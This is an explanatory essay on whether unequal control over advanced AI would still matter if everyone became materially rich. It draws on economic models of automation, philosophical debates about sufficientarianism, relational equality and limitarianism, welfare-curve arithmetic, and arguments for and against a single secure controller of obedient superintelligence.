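# Whether unequal control over AI matters if everyone becomes materially rich

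## The question and the terms it needs

Advanced AI could make everyone rich while leaving the decisions about AI to a few people. Philosophers, economists and AI developers disagree about whether this unequal control would then matter. Some consider it acceptable because everyone would have enough, or would be far better off than now. Others think that living at someone else's discretion is a harm even for people who are treated well. The dispute matters for plans in which one company, state or coalition would first take the lead in AI and then share the benefits.

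Suppose every person receives the equivalent of $2 million a year at today's prices, and AI systems and robots produce the goods and services this money buys. One controller, which may be a person, a company, a state or a coalition, decides what the most capable AI systems do and who may use them. It pays on time and mistreats nobody. The recipients live in material abundance, meaning that every person can buy far more goods and services than a well-off person can today, but they cannot vote the controller out, veto its decisions or build a rival system.

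### Income without labour

In most countries today, people's income and influence both come from the need for their work. Employers pay wages to get that work, and people have leverage because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders. The $2 million scenario is possible only if people can have income without influence.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, modelled how that could happen in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computation into every kind of work that people now do. He assumes that each task takes a finite amount of computation and that the supply of computation grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary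 work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. In the model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of humans would hold back everything else.

From then on a worker is worth the computation that he or she saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computation, H is the computation it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output that one unit of computation yields. Wages stay above zero, and in the model they are on average higher than before AGI. But labour's share of all income is H / (Q + H). H stays roughly fixed while Q grows, so the share falls towards zero. If some supplementary work remains with humans, the fraction is an upper limit on their share.

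If every worker went on strike, output would fall by at most the same fraction, H / (Q + H), which in the long run is close to zero. Whoever owns the computation receives nearly all the income and can pay $2 million a year to people whose work adds almost nothing to output. The result does not include a date for when this would happen. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with about 10²¹ today. By his figures for the human brain, humanity's combined brainpower is still at least thousands of times greater than that of today's computers.

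Rulers have needed people's obedience as well as their work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that the social contract may fail once that need goes. He also fears that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) adds that trained humans are more likely than machines to object to unlawful orders. A controller with such systems could do without both the labour and the consent of the people it pays.

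### Who expects the riches and who doubts them

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, expects abundance for all. At an investment conference, he forecast "universal extremely high income" and better medical care for everyone than the best available now, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*. The quoted remarks give no sum, date or source of funding, though in April 2026 Musk had proposed cheques from the US federal government, according to Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026). Amodei is more guarded about distribution, but he thinks sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible.

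Most economists expect much less. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected US economic growth of about 2.5% a year. The working paper of the same name compares this with official and private baselines of 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5% growth. Their 80% range for 2050 was 1% to 7%, entirely below Amodei's range. They pointed to shortages of energy and chips, the decades that earlier technologies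 took to raise productivity, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy.

They also forecast that, in the rapid scenario, 55% of American adults would still be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. A controller in that economy would still need many people.

Paying $2 million a year to each of eight billion people would take $16 quadrillion a year, roughly 140 times what the world now produces annually at market prices. If all output went to these payments, reaching that level would take about 27 years at 20% annual growth, 52 years at 10%, over 140 years at 3.5%, and about 200 years at 2.5%.

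The $2 million is an assumption meant to isolate the question of control, and it need not be likely. When people are poor, it is hard to tell whether an objection to the powerful is really an objection to the poverty. A smaller payment would raise the same question, though it might change how much people would give up for the money.

### Wealth and control

Inequality of wealth is a difference in what people can buy, while inequality of control is a difference in who decides. Either can exist without the other, at least in principle. In the scenario, the controller's directors might draw the same $2 million as everyone else, so incomes would be equal even though one body decided everything about AI. Conversely, some people might own a thousand times more than their neighbours in a country where an elected assembly governed the AI systems and every vote counted the same.

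Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, sort proposals for sharing AI's gains in just this way. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set aside how much money each scheme would pay and rank the schemes by the control they give people over the capital that earns it. Any of them could in principle deliver the $2 million:

- Under philanthropy, the owners of the machines give money away and the recipients control nothing.
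- Under a universal basic income, the state sends everyone cash. Citizens can influence the companies only by voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate them.
- Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares. It can act as a shareholder as well as a lawmaker, and it keeps its dividends if a company moves abroad.
- Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, with or without votes attached.
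- At the far end, each citizen also holds a "kill switch", a device that can redirect, stop or even destroy some piece of the machinery. Trammell and Ho include it to mark the limit of the scale and warn of the risks.

They acknowledge that the ranking is rough. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of scattered shareholdings would. But the list shows that the size of a payment doesn't determine how much control comes with it. Mint's *Safety net cue* describes two offers from October 2026: Musk's stated intention to give every American child one SpaceX share, and Anthropic's commitment of 5% of its shares to a fund for problems that AI causes. Both would spread wealth, but one share carries at most a vote too small to decide anything, and a fund gives the public control only if the public governs it.

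Great wealth can buy control. Amodei treats "economic concentration of power" as a separate problem from job loss and inequality. He worries that a small group could come to dictate government policy while ordinary citizens have no economic leverage left. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US output, equivalent to some $600 billion today, and that Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, is already larger. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power in his own industry that came about "almost by accident".

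### Three questions

People who argue about the scenario often answer different questions. It helps to keep three of them apart.

*Would the riches last?* A controller that needs nothing from the recipients can stop paying them, or start mistreating them, without losing anything. Trammell and Ho give a historical version of this worry. Democracy and the welfare state developed after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because industry needed skilled workers in cities, who could then organise and strike. If those workers are no longer needed, democracy and the welfare state may disappear too. Trammell and Ho also offer a reply: rich countries today make large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour employers hardly value, and nothing requires such transfers to end. The comparison is imperfect, because pensioners vote and the workers who pay for them expect to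 grow old. The example shows that transfers can continue when the recipients' own labour is no longer useful, but not whether they would continue if nobody's labour were useful and the recipients had no vote.

*Is unequal control bad in itself?* To test this, suppose that a mechanism nobody can alter pays each person $2 million a year forever, and that the controller never harms anyone. If something is still wrong, it must be the distribution of control. The possibility that the controller might turn cruel is a reason to doubt that the good treatment would last, but it doesn't settle whether there would be anything to object to if it did last.

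*How much material gain could outweigh it?* Someone may think that having no say is bad and still accept it for enough material gain, as people accept having employers and landlords. The answer is likely to vary from person to person, since the payment multiplies the income of someone who lives on $1,000 a year by 2,000 and that of someone on $200,000 by ten. It also depends on the alternative. Someone might prefer the $2 million to the present world, but not to a world in which everyone receives $500,000 and has a vote on how AI is used.

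If everyone becomes rich, people who don't think unequal control over AI is bad in itself only need to worry about the risk of losing that wealth. Anyone who does think it is bad in itself still has to say how bad it is, so that it can be weighed against the benefits of the wealth.

### Terms

*Domination* means being subject to someone else's power to interfere arbitrarily in one's choices, whether or not they ever use it. Power is arbitrary when its holder may use it at will, without having to answer to the interests and opinions of the people it affects. By this definition, the recipients in the scenario are dominated if the controller could cut off their payments or their access to AI at will, even if it is benevolent and never would.

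The *threshold of enough* is the level of goods, or of whatever else matters, at which a person has enough for a good life. Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires everyone to reach this level but does not require everyone to have the same amount.

People *stand as equals* when none of them ranks above another in their dealings, so each can make claims on the others and must answer to them. Relational egalitarians think equality consists in relating this way, and they care about how goods are distributed mainly because it affects whether people do.

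A *lead-then-share proposal* is a plan in which one actor gains a decisive advantage in AI and then shares its benefits with others. The leader may give others income, products or access to AI, which is *benefit sharing*. It may also give them votes, vetoes, ownership or independent capacity that they can use to check its power, which is *power sharing*.

### What evidence can bear on each question

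Whether the riches would last is largely an empirical question. Economic models show how much bargaining power people would keep if machines did the work. Historical cases of populations that were well provided for but had no political power show how long the provision lasted and what ended it. Both kinds of evidence are limited because every past ruler needed human soldiers and officials.

Whether unequal control is bad in itself is a philosophical question. A careful experiment can show that people dislike losing a decision right (the entitlement to make a given choice themselves) even when the outcome is the same. That would be evidence against the theory that people care only about outcomes, but it would not prove that the loss is bad, since people can want things that do them no good.

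Measurement can help most with the trade between control and money. Experimenters can observe the control premium, the money a person gives up to keep the right to make a decision, beyond what that right adds to their payoff. But the stakes in these experiments are small and usually concern a single choice. Researchers can use surveys to ask about far larger stakes, such as giving up democracy for a higher income, but respondents don't actually give up or receive anything, and no study has been able to offer its subjects $2 million a year for life.

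## Arguments that having enough is all that matters

One defence of the $2 million scenario is that nobody in it lacks anything important, so nobody has grounds to complain that the controller has more. This defence draws on sufficientarianism, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out in its best-known modern form in his essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Frankfurt was writing about money, and his reasoning is difficult to extend to power.

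### Frankfurt on having enough money

Frankfurt claimed that differences in money among people who all have enough are "of no moral consequence" (quoted in Timmer 2021, *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*). He thought inequality should trouble us only because some people have too little. As evidence, he pointed out that hardly anyone minds the gap between the well-to-do and the rich. He also thought that caring about equality for its own sake does harm, because someone who compares his income with his neighbour's isn't asking what he needs the money for. *Sufficiency or Priority?* (Benbaji 2006) quotes his complaint that this concern distracts people from finding out what they themselves care about.

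In Frankfurt's sense, a person has enough money if he is content with what he has, or if it would be reasonable for him to be content. He may still have a use for more. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) quotes a fuller version, in which such a person does not, or cannot reasonably, blame whatever is wrong with his life on having too little money. Suppose someone receives $2 million a year but is unhappy because she has no say over AI. She has enough money by this test, since another million wouldn't help, but the test doesn't settle whether she has some other complaint.

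Frankfurt left room for other objections to inequality. In *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote more cautiously that differences among people with enough money would be "of no special or deliberate concern". Deveaux (2017) notes in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* that he accepted that large gaps in wealth may need limiting where they endanger democracy. He also insisted that his arguments had no political implications, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Using his argument to defend someone's control over AI therefore goes further than he did.

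### Crisp's rich and super-rich

The philosopher Roger Crisp developed a version of sufficientarianism about well-being, meaning how good a person's life is for that person. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) first rejected equality as an ideal, partly because it gives a reason to make some people worse off even when nobody gains. He then considered the priority view, which many philosophers prefer and which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

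Crisp tested the priority view with some arithmetic. Suppose that raising a person from level 1 of well-being to level 2 has a moral weight of 100, from 2 to 3 a weight of 99, and so on down to a weight of 1 at the top. We can either relieve the pain of ten people who are doing badly, raising each from 1 to 51, or give a very good chocolate to 15,000 people who are doing extremely well, raising each from 98 to 99. The pain relief is worth 3,775 per person, or 37,750 in all. The chocolate is worth only 3 per person, but 45,000 in all. According to the priority view, we should therefore give out the chocolates, which Crisp thought unacceptable.

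One way to repair the view is to give less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are better off. Crisp objects to this repair with his Beverly Hills case, in which you can give fine wine either to ten Rich people, raising each person's well-being from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 Super-rich people, raising each from 90 to 92. The repaired view could favour the ten Rich, which Crisp found absurd. He thought there would be no reason to favour the Rich even if both groups were the same size and gained the same amount. If he is right, priority for the worse off must stop at some level of well-being.

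To explain why priority for the worse off stops at a threshold, Crisp imagined an impartial spectator who puts herself in everyone's place and feels compassion for those who are badly off. She gives absolute priority to helping people below the threshold, as long as the benefit isn't trivial. Her compassion ends when a person's life is good enough. She still cares about people above that point, and would want to cure a flourishing person's headache, but she doesn't give extra weight to the worse off among them.

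Crisp suggested that above the threshold it might be right simply to produce as much well-being as possible. On that view, a controller that kept a valuable medical treatment to itself when billions could have benefited might still be acting wrongly, because of the lost well-being rather than the inequality.

He was less sure where the threshold lies. He put it above the satisfaction of needs, because a compassionate spectator would still favour some transfers to poor people whose needs are met but who live among the very wealthy. His intuition was that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. But he asked whether the spectator would set the threshold much higher if she knew of trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth, and he found this hard to answer. The same doubt would arise if someone who controlled AI used it to live for centuries while everyone else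 had eighty good years.

### The argument applied to AI

Paula Casal's article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims that sufficientarians often make together. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to have enough. The negative thesis is that once they do, requirements such as equality or priority for the worse off no longer apply.

Almost anyone can accept the positive thesis. Vandamme points out in *Why not More Equality?* that it can be part of a larger theory, including an egalitarian one. Someone who accepts only this thesis has a strong reason to want everyone to receive the $2 million, but she can still object that the controller has too much. The controller's extra share is harmless only if the negative thesis is also true.

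Applied to AI abundance, the argument can be set out as follows:

1. Justice requires people to have enough material goods, or enough of the well-being that such goods bring.
2. With $2 million a year, everyone has enough, and will go on having enough.
3. Once everyone has enough, inequalities above the threshold raise no further claim of justice.
4. The controller's greater control over AI is an inequality above the threshold.
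5. Therefore the controller's greater control raises no claim of justice.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Premise 3 is the negative thesis. The other three depend on what people must have enough of.

### Enough of what?

If the answer is money, Frankfurt's claim is that differences in money don't matter once everyone has enough of it. But control over AI isn't a sum of money, so the controller's advantage isn't a difference in money, and premise 4 is false. The argument would need the further premise that justice concerns only money. Few people believe that, since hardly anyone would support a law that took the vote away from everyone earning over $200,000 on the ground that they already had enough. In a related reply to Frankfurt in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Rondel (2016) argued that equality is most convincing as an ideal for how people relate to one another,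 whereas Frankfurt attacked it as an ideal for how much each person should have.

The argument is stronger if what people need enough of is well-being. Control would then matter only through its effect on how good people's lives are, which would make premise 4 plausible. But premise 2 would need more defence, because it would hold only if a life with no say over AI can be good enough. Sufficientarians set the threshold for a good enough life in different ways, and whether such a life meets it depends on which threshold is used.

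Frankfurt set the threshold for having enough at contentment, and so did Robert Huseby, a later defender of the view. If the test is actual contentment, people who have never wanted a say over AI have enough, and so do people whom the controller has persuaded to stop wanting one. That makes it a poor test when the controller runs the systems people rely on for information and advice. If the test is reasonable contentment, we still have to decide whether it is reasonable to be content without a say, which is the original question.

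Crisp's threshold leaves a similar gap because he didn't commit to one theory of well-being. If well-being is pleasure, having no say is bad only when it makes people unhappy. If it is getting what one wants, the harm depends on whether people want a say. Some philosophers think certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. They could count self-government among these things, and then $2 million a year might not be enough.

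David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen reject both money and well-being as the measure. They start from capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be, and argue that there is a separate threshold for each central capability. In a 2015 article they described having enough as freedom from duress, or "freedom from significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life". A gentle controller that never threatened anyone might meet that standard. Their later paper makes it harder to meet. Axelsen and Nielsen (2017), in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, sort the central capabilities into three groups:

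- Physical needs, such as food, health and shelter. One person's share doesn't lose value because another's is larger, so a decent amount is enough.
- The abilities of an agent, such as critical thinking, education and work. These don't have to be equal in themselves, but what a person can do with them often depends on what others have. A degree, for example, is worth less in a job market where everyone has a better one.
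- The abilities of a social being, such as voting, free association, decent status and not being dominated. A larger share for one person makes everyone else's worth less, so people have enough only when they have roughly equal shares.

If one investor holds 51% of the votes in a company, the other shareholders can't outvote him, however many shares each of them owns.

By this standard premise 2 is false. The recipients have plenty of food, housing and medicine, but they have hardly any political influence and are subject to a controller that can do as it likes. Axelsen and Nielsen also rule out compensation between capabilities, so better health can't make up for curtailed political rights. Paying the recipients $3 million instead of $2 million wouldn't make up for them either. The arrangement is therefore objectionable on the positive thesis alone, because the recipients are below one of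 the thresholds.

A defender of AI abundance could reply that this is a demand for equality under another name. If "enough" political influence means an equal amount, "enough" adds little to "equal". Axelsen and Nielsen would answer that, as well as having less influence than others, the unequal voter has a vote that can no longer achieve its purpose. That seems right about votes, but it is less clear for the other things on their list, such as status, where they rely partly on the claim that a lower rank damages self-respect.

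They also acknowledge that leaving policymakers unable to compare capabilities on a single scale may look like a weakness of their view. Someone who lives on $1,000 a year in a democracy lacks enough, and so does someone with $2 million a year and no vote. Both situations are unacceptable under the theory, but it provides no rate at which to trade one shortfall against the other, so it would be of little help to a poor person who has to choose between them.

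Having enough may also require having it securely. If so, the recipients don't have enough while the controller is free to stop the payments, even in years when it pays in full. Premise 2 would then fail even if money is all that counts.

### Casal's objection and the replies

One objection to premise 3 is Casal's argument that sufficientarians had not shown that distribution above the threshold doesn't matter. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, gives the example of a billionaire and someone who is only just above the threshold. Shields, in a 2016 book that Vandamme discusses, describes a regressive tax that takes more from the worse off than from the better off when both have enough. In the $2 million scenario, the equivalent would be a controller that charged everyone else for its data centres and paid nothing itself. A strict believer in the negative thesis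 couldn't call the charge unjust as long as it left people with enough.

Crisp responded that such cases only show that the threshold should be higher. If people just above it seem to have a claim, they don't yet have enough. Benbaji thinks that because Crisp gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, raising it makes that priority stranger. If enough meant $2 million a year, a modest gain for someone on $1.9 million would take precedence over an enormous gain for millions of people on $2.1 million. Benbaji also quotes Richard Arneson, a critic who sees a smooth range of better and worse lives and no reason to draw the line at one point rather than slightly higher or lower.

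Benbaji notes that a weaker sufficientarianism avoids the problem. It gives extra weight to the worse off, but that weight shrinks gradually as people approach the threshold and reaches zero there. This version suits a defender of AI abundance quite well, because everyone in her scenario is far above any ordinary threshold and she doesn't need to say much about people just below it. But she still has to defend the claim that the weight reaches zero.

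Shields replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis, which says that once people have secured enough, the rate at which our reasons to benefit them further weaken changes abruptly. For example, those reasons might weaken slowly as a person's life improves, then drop sharply at the threshold, though they need not disappear. Shields thinks the shift thesis is compatible with many views about what applies above the threshold, including egalitarian ones. Timmer defines sufficientarianism even more loosely, as the view that we have a non-instrumental reason to prioritize benefits below a threshold over benefits above it. On either definition, a sufficientarian can still object to the controller.

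Vandamme describes Shields as agnostic about inequality among people who have enough, whereas Frankfurt was indifferent to it. Vandamme thinks agnosticism makes practical sense today, because hundreds of millions of people lack basic necessities and it would be odd to spend much effort on how the comfortable compare with the rich. Some sufficientarians may assume that inequality above the threshold will never become a practical question, because lifting everyone over the threshold will take centuries. Vandamme considers that a mistake, since rich societies already provide many services to people who have enough. The assumption would be even more mistaken under material abundance. If nobody lacked material goods, no material need would take priority over the objection to unequal control, and Shields's shift thesis would give no reason to ignore that objection.

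There is also some evidence that hierarchy harms people who have enough money. Deveaux relies on the Whitehall studies of British civil servants. The first began in 1967 and followed more than 18,000 men. Those in the lowest grades had three times the rate of heart disease of those in the highest, although all of them earned well above the poverty line. Smoking, obesity and similar factors accounted for only about a third of the variation in deaths from heart disease. The researchers attributed much of the rest to stress and a weaker sense of control. A second study, of over 10,000 men and women, also found that low job status predicted a much higher risk of heart disease.

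This is a problem for anyone who thinks that inequality hurts people only by making them poor. It is less of a problem for sufficientarians such as Axelsen and Nielsen, who would count the heart disease as a shortfall in health. The finding is also hard to apply to the $2 million scenario, because the civil servants had superiors giving them orders every day, and recipients who didn't need to work might not. An 18-year Finnish study that Deveaux also cites found that unpredictability at work mattered more than lack of autonomy. If that is right, a controller that paid on time every year might cause less stress than an ordinary employer. The studies are also observational, so other differences between senior and junior staff could explain some of the result.

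### Upper limits

Some philosophers would set a maximum as well as a minimum for how much people have. Ingrid Robeyns coined the term *limitarianism* in 2017 for the view that it is wrong to have more than a certain amount of some goods. Hickey argues that sufficientarians should adopt such a limit because it lets them say which inequalities above the threshold matter. Suppose that $15,000 a year is just enough. The difference between $60,000 and $65,000 may then not matter, while the difference between $15,000 and $1 million does, because the person with $1 million is above the upper limit.

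Huseby has moved in a similar direction. He now distinguishes two thresholds. It is especially important that people reach the first, and questions of justice no longer arise above the second, which may be much higher. People between the two have enough in one sense but still have claims against those at the top. The recipients in the $2 million scenario might be between the two, in which case premise 3 would be false of them even though they had reached the first threshold.

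Robeyns gave two main reasons for a ceiling on wealth: the surplus wealth of the very rich could meet other people's urgent needs, and the very rich can turn money into political power. The first reason would no longer apply under abundance, since nobody would have urgent material needs. The second would still apply, but a limit on wealth might not address it, because the controller's directors could stay well within the limit and still decide everything about AI. A limitarian who is worried about power would have to limit control directly.

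Limitarianism may not apply to a world where everyone is rich. Hickey notes that its supporters proposed it for present conditions, in which many people lack enough. But he also offers a more general argument for limits. Suppose ten people share thirty units of a resource, and each is entitled to two. No one may take more than twelve, because the other nine are entitled to eighteen between them. As long as the total is fixed and everyone is entitled to some of it, there is a maximum that any one person can rightly hold.

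Hickey doubts that abundance could remove the fixed total, partly because people will always compete for status and other goods whose value depends on having more than others. Control is an even clearer example, because robots that can make more houses still can't increase the number of people who have the final say over a given decision. If everyone is entitled to some share of control over AI, one party holding all of it would violate that entitlement however much the economy grows.

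### What the Beverly Hills case can show

Many of these arguments rely on reactions to imaginary cases, especially Crisp's wine example. The example is good evidence against the claim that benefits to the worse off *always* matter more, because one convincing exception refutes a universal claim. But it gives weaker support to another universal claim, that inequality among people with enough never matters. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian whom Benbaji discusses, holds that unfair inequality matters less at high levels of well-being than at low ones. He could therefore explain why the wine seems unimportant without concluding that a far larger inequality would be unimportant too.

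Crisp also distrusted egalitarian reactions because, he suggested, our concern with relative position may have begun as envy, which sympathy then extended to other people's disadvantages. He offered this only as a hypothesis that egalitarians need to answer. Vandamme replies that a judgement can come from a bad motive and still be correct, and that indifference to inequality may also have a suspect source, since it is convenient for people who are well off, as most professional philosophers are. People who expect to be close to whoever controls AI should be wary of their own reactions for the same reason.

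The Beverly Hills case also differs from the $2 million scenario in its details. Its two groups are ten points of well-being apart, neither can do anything to the other, and the choice concerns a single supply of wine. When Temkin criticised the example, Crisp explained in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003) that the numbers stood for well-being, not wealth, and that he hadn't meant to describe situations possible in our world. This is a fair answer to the objection that the super-rich would probably exploit the rich, but it also means that we can't learn much from the example about a world in which one party permanently makes the decisions for everyone else.

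The person who hands out the wine in Crisp's example has power over both the Rich and the Super-rich. Crisp puts the reader in that role and asks which group to favour, but he doesn't ask whether either group could object to depending on the reader's choice. The controller of AI is in the same position as the person with the wine. Even if the Rich have no claim against the Super-rich, either group may still have a claim against whoever decides what they receive.

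## Arguments from how well off each person is

A defender of AI abundance can give up the idea of a threshold. On the absolute-welfare view, we judge an arrangement only by how well each person's life goes, not by how people compare or who holds power. More welfare is always better for a person, so the defender doesn't have to say how much is enough. If everyone's life goes far better than before, it is no objection that life goes better still for whoever controls the AI.

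This view draws support from the levelling-down objection, Crisp's complaint that equality gives a reason to make some people worse off even when nobody gains.

Distribution can still matter, as it does for Crisp above the threshold, because the money the controller keeps could have improved other people's lives. The size of that improvement depends on how much welfare people gain from extra money when they are already rich.

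### What money adds for someone already rich

Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a person's welfare, u, for each amount of yearly spending, c. One example is

u(c) = 1 − 20,000/c

Welfare is 0 at $20,000 a year and approaches 1, without ever reaching it, as a person gets richer. At $2 million a year it is 0.99, so that person already has 99% of the welfare that money can add above $20,000. A controller who spends $2 trillion a year, a million times as much, has less than 0.01 more.

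Another common choice is the natural logarithm, u(c) = ln c, which has no ceiling. Every hundredfold rise in spending adds 4.6, so a citizen who goes from spending $20,000 to $2 million gains 4.6. The controller, who spends $2 trillion, is three more hundredfold rises above that. This puts the controller 13.8 above the citizen, three times as much as the citizen gained by becoming rich.

Both curves belong to a family in which a number, γ, sets how fast extra money loses its value. When spending rises by 1%, the welfare from one more dollar falls by about γ%. The logarithm has γ = 1 and the first curve has γ = 2. Any γ above 1 gives a ceiling, and the share of the possible gain above $20,000 that a person has reached is

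1 − (20,000/c)^(γ − 1)

The ceiling can be a long way off if γ is between 1 and 2. *Relationship Between the Uncompensated Price-Elasticity and the Income-Elasticity of Demand* (2016), a study of consumer demand, assumes an average γ of 1.26 in its simulations. At that value, someone with $2 million a year would have 70% of what money can give, and reaching 99% would take about $1 trillion a year.

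| Yearly spending | γ = 2: share of possible gain | γ = 1.26: share of possible gain | γ = 1 (logarithm): gain over $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 90% | 45% | 2.3 |
| $2 million | 99% | 70% | 4.6 |
| $2 billion | 99.999% | 95% | 11.5 |
| $2 trillion | almost 100% | 99% | 18.4 |

On the absolute-welfare view, the gap between citizen and controller is not in itself grounds for complaint, but citizens could still gain from sharing, by an amount that depends on the welfare curve. Suppose the controller keeps as much as it pays out to everyone else. If it handed over its half, each citizen would have $4 million instead of $2 million. On the logarithmic curve, this would add 0.69 to each person's welfare, which is 15% of what they gained by going from $20,000 to $2 million. With γ = 2, it would add 0.005, about 0.5% of the corresponding gain.

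In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) found a similar sensitivity to γ when he asked how much danger people should accept for growth. He imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year it runs. With γ = 1, the best policy is to run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk for a 57% gain. Jones says he made up the risk figures, and his model does not cover who controls AI, but the same reasoning applies to anything else people might give up for riches.

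This is a problem for a defender who relies on γ = 2. The ceiling that makes the controller's trillions nearly worthless also makes the citizens' millions worth little to anyone who was comfortable before. Someone on $200,000 a year already has 90% of what money can give, so $2 million adds only nine percentage points, and even a modest loss of another kind could outweigh that. The logarithm gives more value to both the citizens' riches and the money the controller keeps.

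Jones also points out that longer life does not have diminishing returns. If the controller lived for 800 years while everyone else lived for 80, it would have about ten times as much lifetime welfare as each of them, even with γ = 2. If it kept a treatment for ageing to itself, others would lose a great deal on any of these curves.

### What happiness surveys show about the curve

Over the incomes researchers have studied, the evidence mostly favours the logarithm. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Killingsworth collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults on how they felt at that moment. Both their feelings and their life satisfaction rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, with the same slope for high and low earners. An earlier survey by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found that daily emotions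 stopped improving at about $75,000. *Income and emotional well-being* (2024) also found a plateau, but at around $200,000.

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth then compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy groups, of 49 and 2,129 people, and found the wealthy substantially happier. He told Knowledge at Wharton that if money ever stops making a difference, it probably does so at a much higher level than researchers used to think. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* used algorithms to fit the relationship between income and wellbeing without assuming its shape. It also found that wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income, at least up to incomes of about 180,000 in local currency.

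We can't learn much from this evidence about the difference between having $2 million and having $2 trillion. Happiness questionnaires have a highest possible answer, so reported happiness can't keep rising forever even if welfare does. The studies also compare richer and poorer people living at the same time, so part of the richer people's extra happiness may come from being ahead of others. That part would disappear if everyone became rich together.

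### A moon for everyone

*Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, argues that people's relative wealth could become fixed once AI does all the work. Nobody could move up by working or founding a company, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune would grow at the same rate. The best case would be a society like Norway, but much richer, more unequal and static. The essay's main objection is that people without capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world, and their ambitions would be limited to competing for status among people they know.

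The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*. He allows that even a little redistribution might let the poor "live like kings", and gives several reasons to doubt that the inequality would last or do much harm:

- Voters might tax wealth until fortunes grew more slowly than the economy, which would eventually make everyone equal. He finds this quite likely.
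- The world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has 400 billion stars, so most people might never meet anyone richer than themselves.
- If only land on Earth and ancient artefacts remained scarce, some people would own more of these prestige goods than others, which doesn't strike him as a very harmful inequality.

He went further in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), a half-joking reply to well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He tells them "you'll be fine" even if a few oligarchs capture everything. He reasons that because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

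Alexander gives a good answer to the fear of being poor, provided the gifts arrive, though *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive such a transition. But receiving a moon would not resolve the complaint about ambition. Alexander tells his readers that if these are their last years to get rich, they are also their last years to make a mark on the world. In one of his scenarios, each plutocrat rules a colony as an immortal god-king and has to attract subjects by offering them better conditions. The subjects have some power because they can leave, but under a single controller they would have nowhere else to go.

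### The case for a secure controller

Some people think concentrated control over AI could be the safer way to make everyone well off. Seth Herd defends this view against a writer called cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). They discuss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that reliably obeys whoever controls it.

Herd argues that a fully secure controller has less reason to harm anyone. Past rulers had rivals, and losing power could mean torture and death for them and their families. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, and would also have an honest adviser. Herd believes most people wish others more good than ill. Acting on even slight goodwill would cost such a ruler almost nothing, because 1% of a vastly larger economy could give people more than they have ever had.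 He also expects secure rulers to become better people over time.

His other reason is that spreading such AI widely could be worse. If many people had systems that could invent weapons and build still more powerful AI, a single vicious person might cause a catastrophe. Preventing that would require monitoring everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would again hold concentrated power. Herd is tentative about all this. He would rather nobody built such systems until there are better plans, and he estimates a 1–10% risk of a horrible outcome if the people most likely to gain control do so.

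This argument depends heavily on the absolute-welfare view, because giving 1% to everyone else counts as a success only if we consider what they receive and ignore the other 99%.

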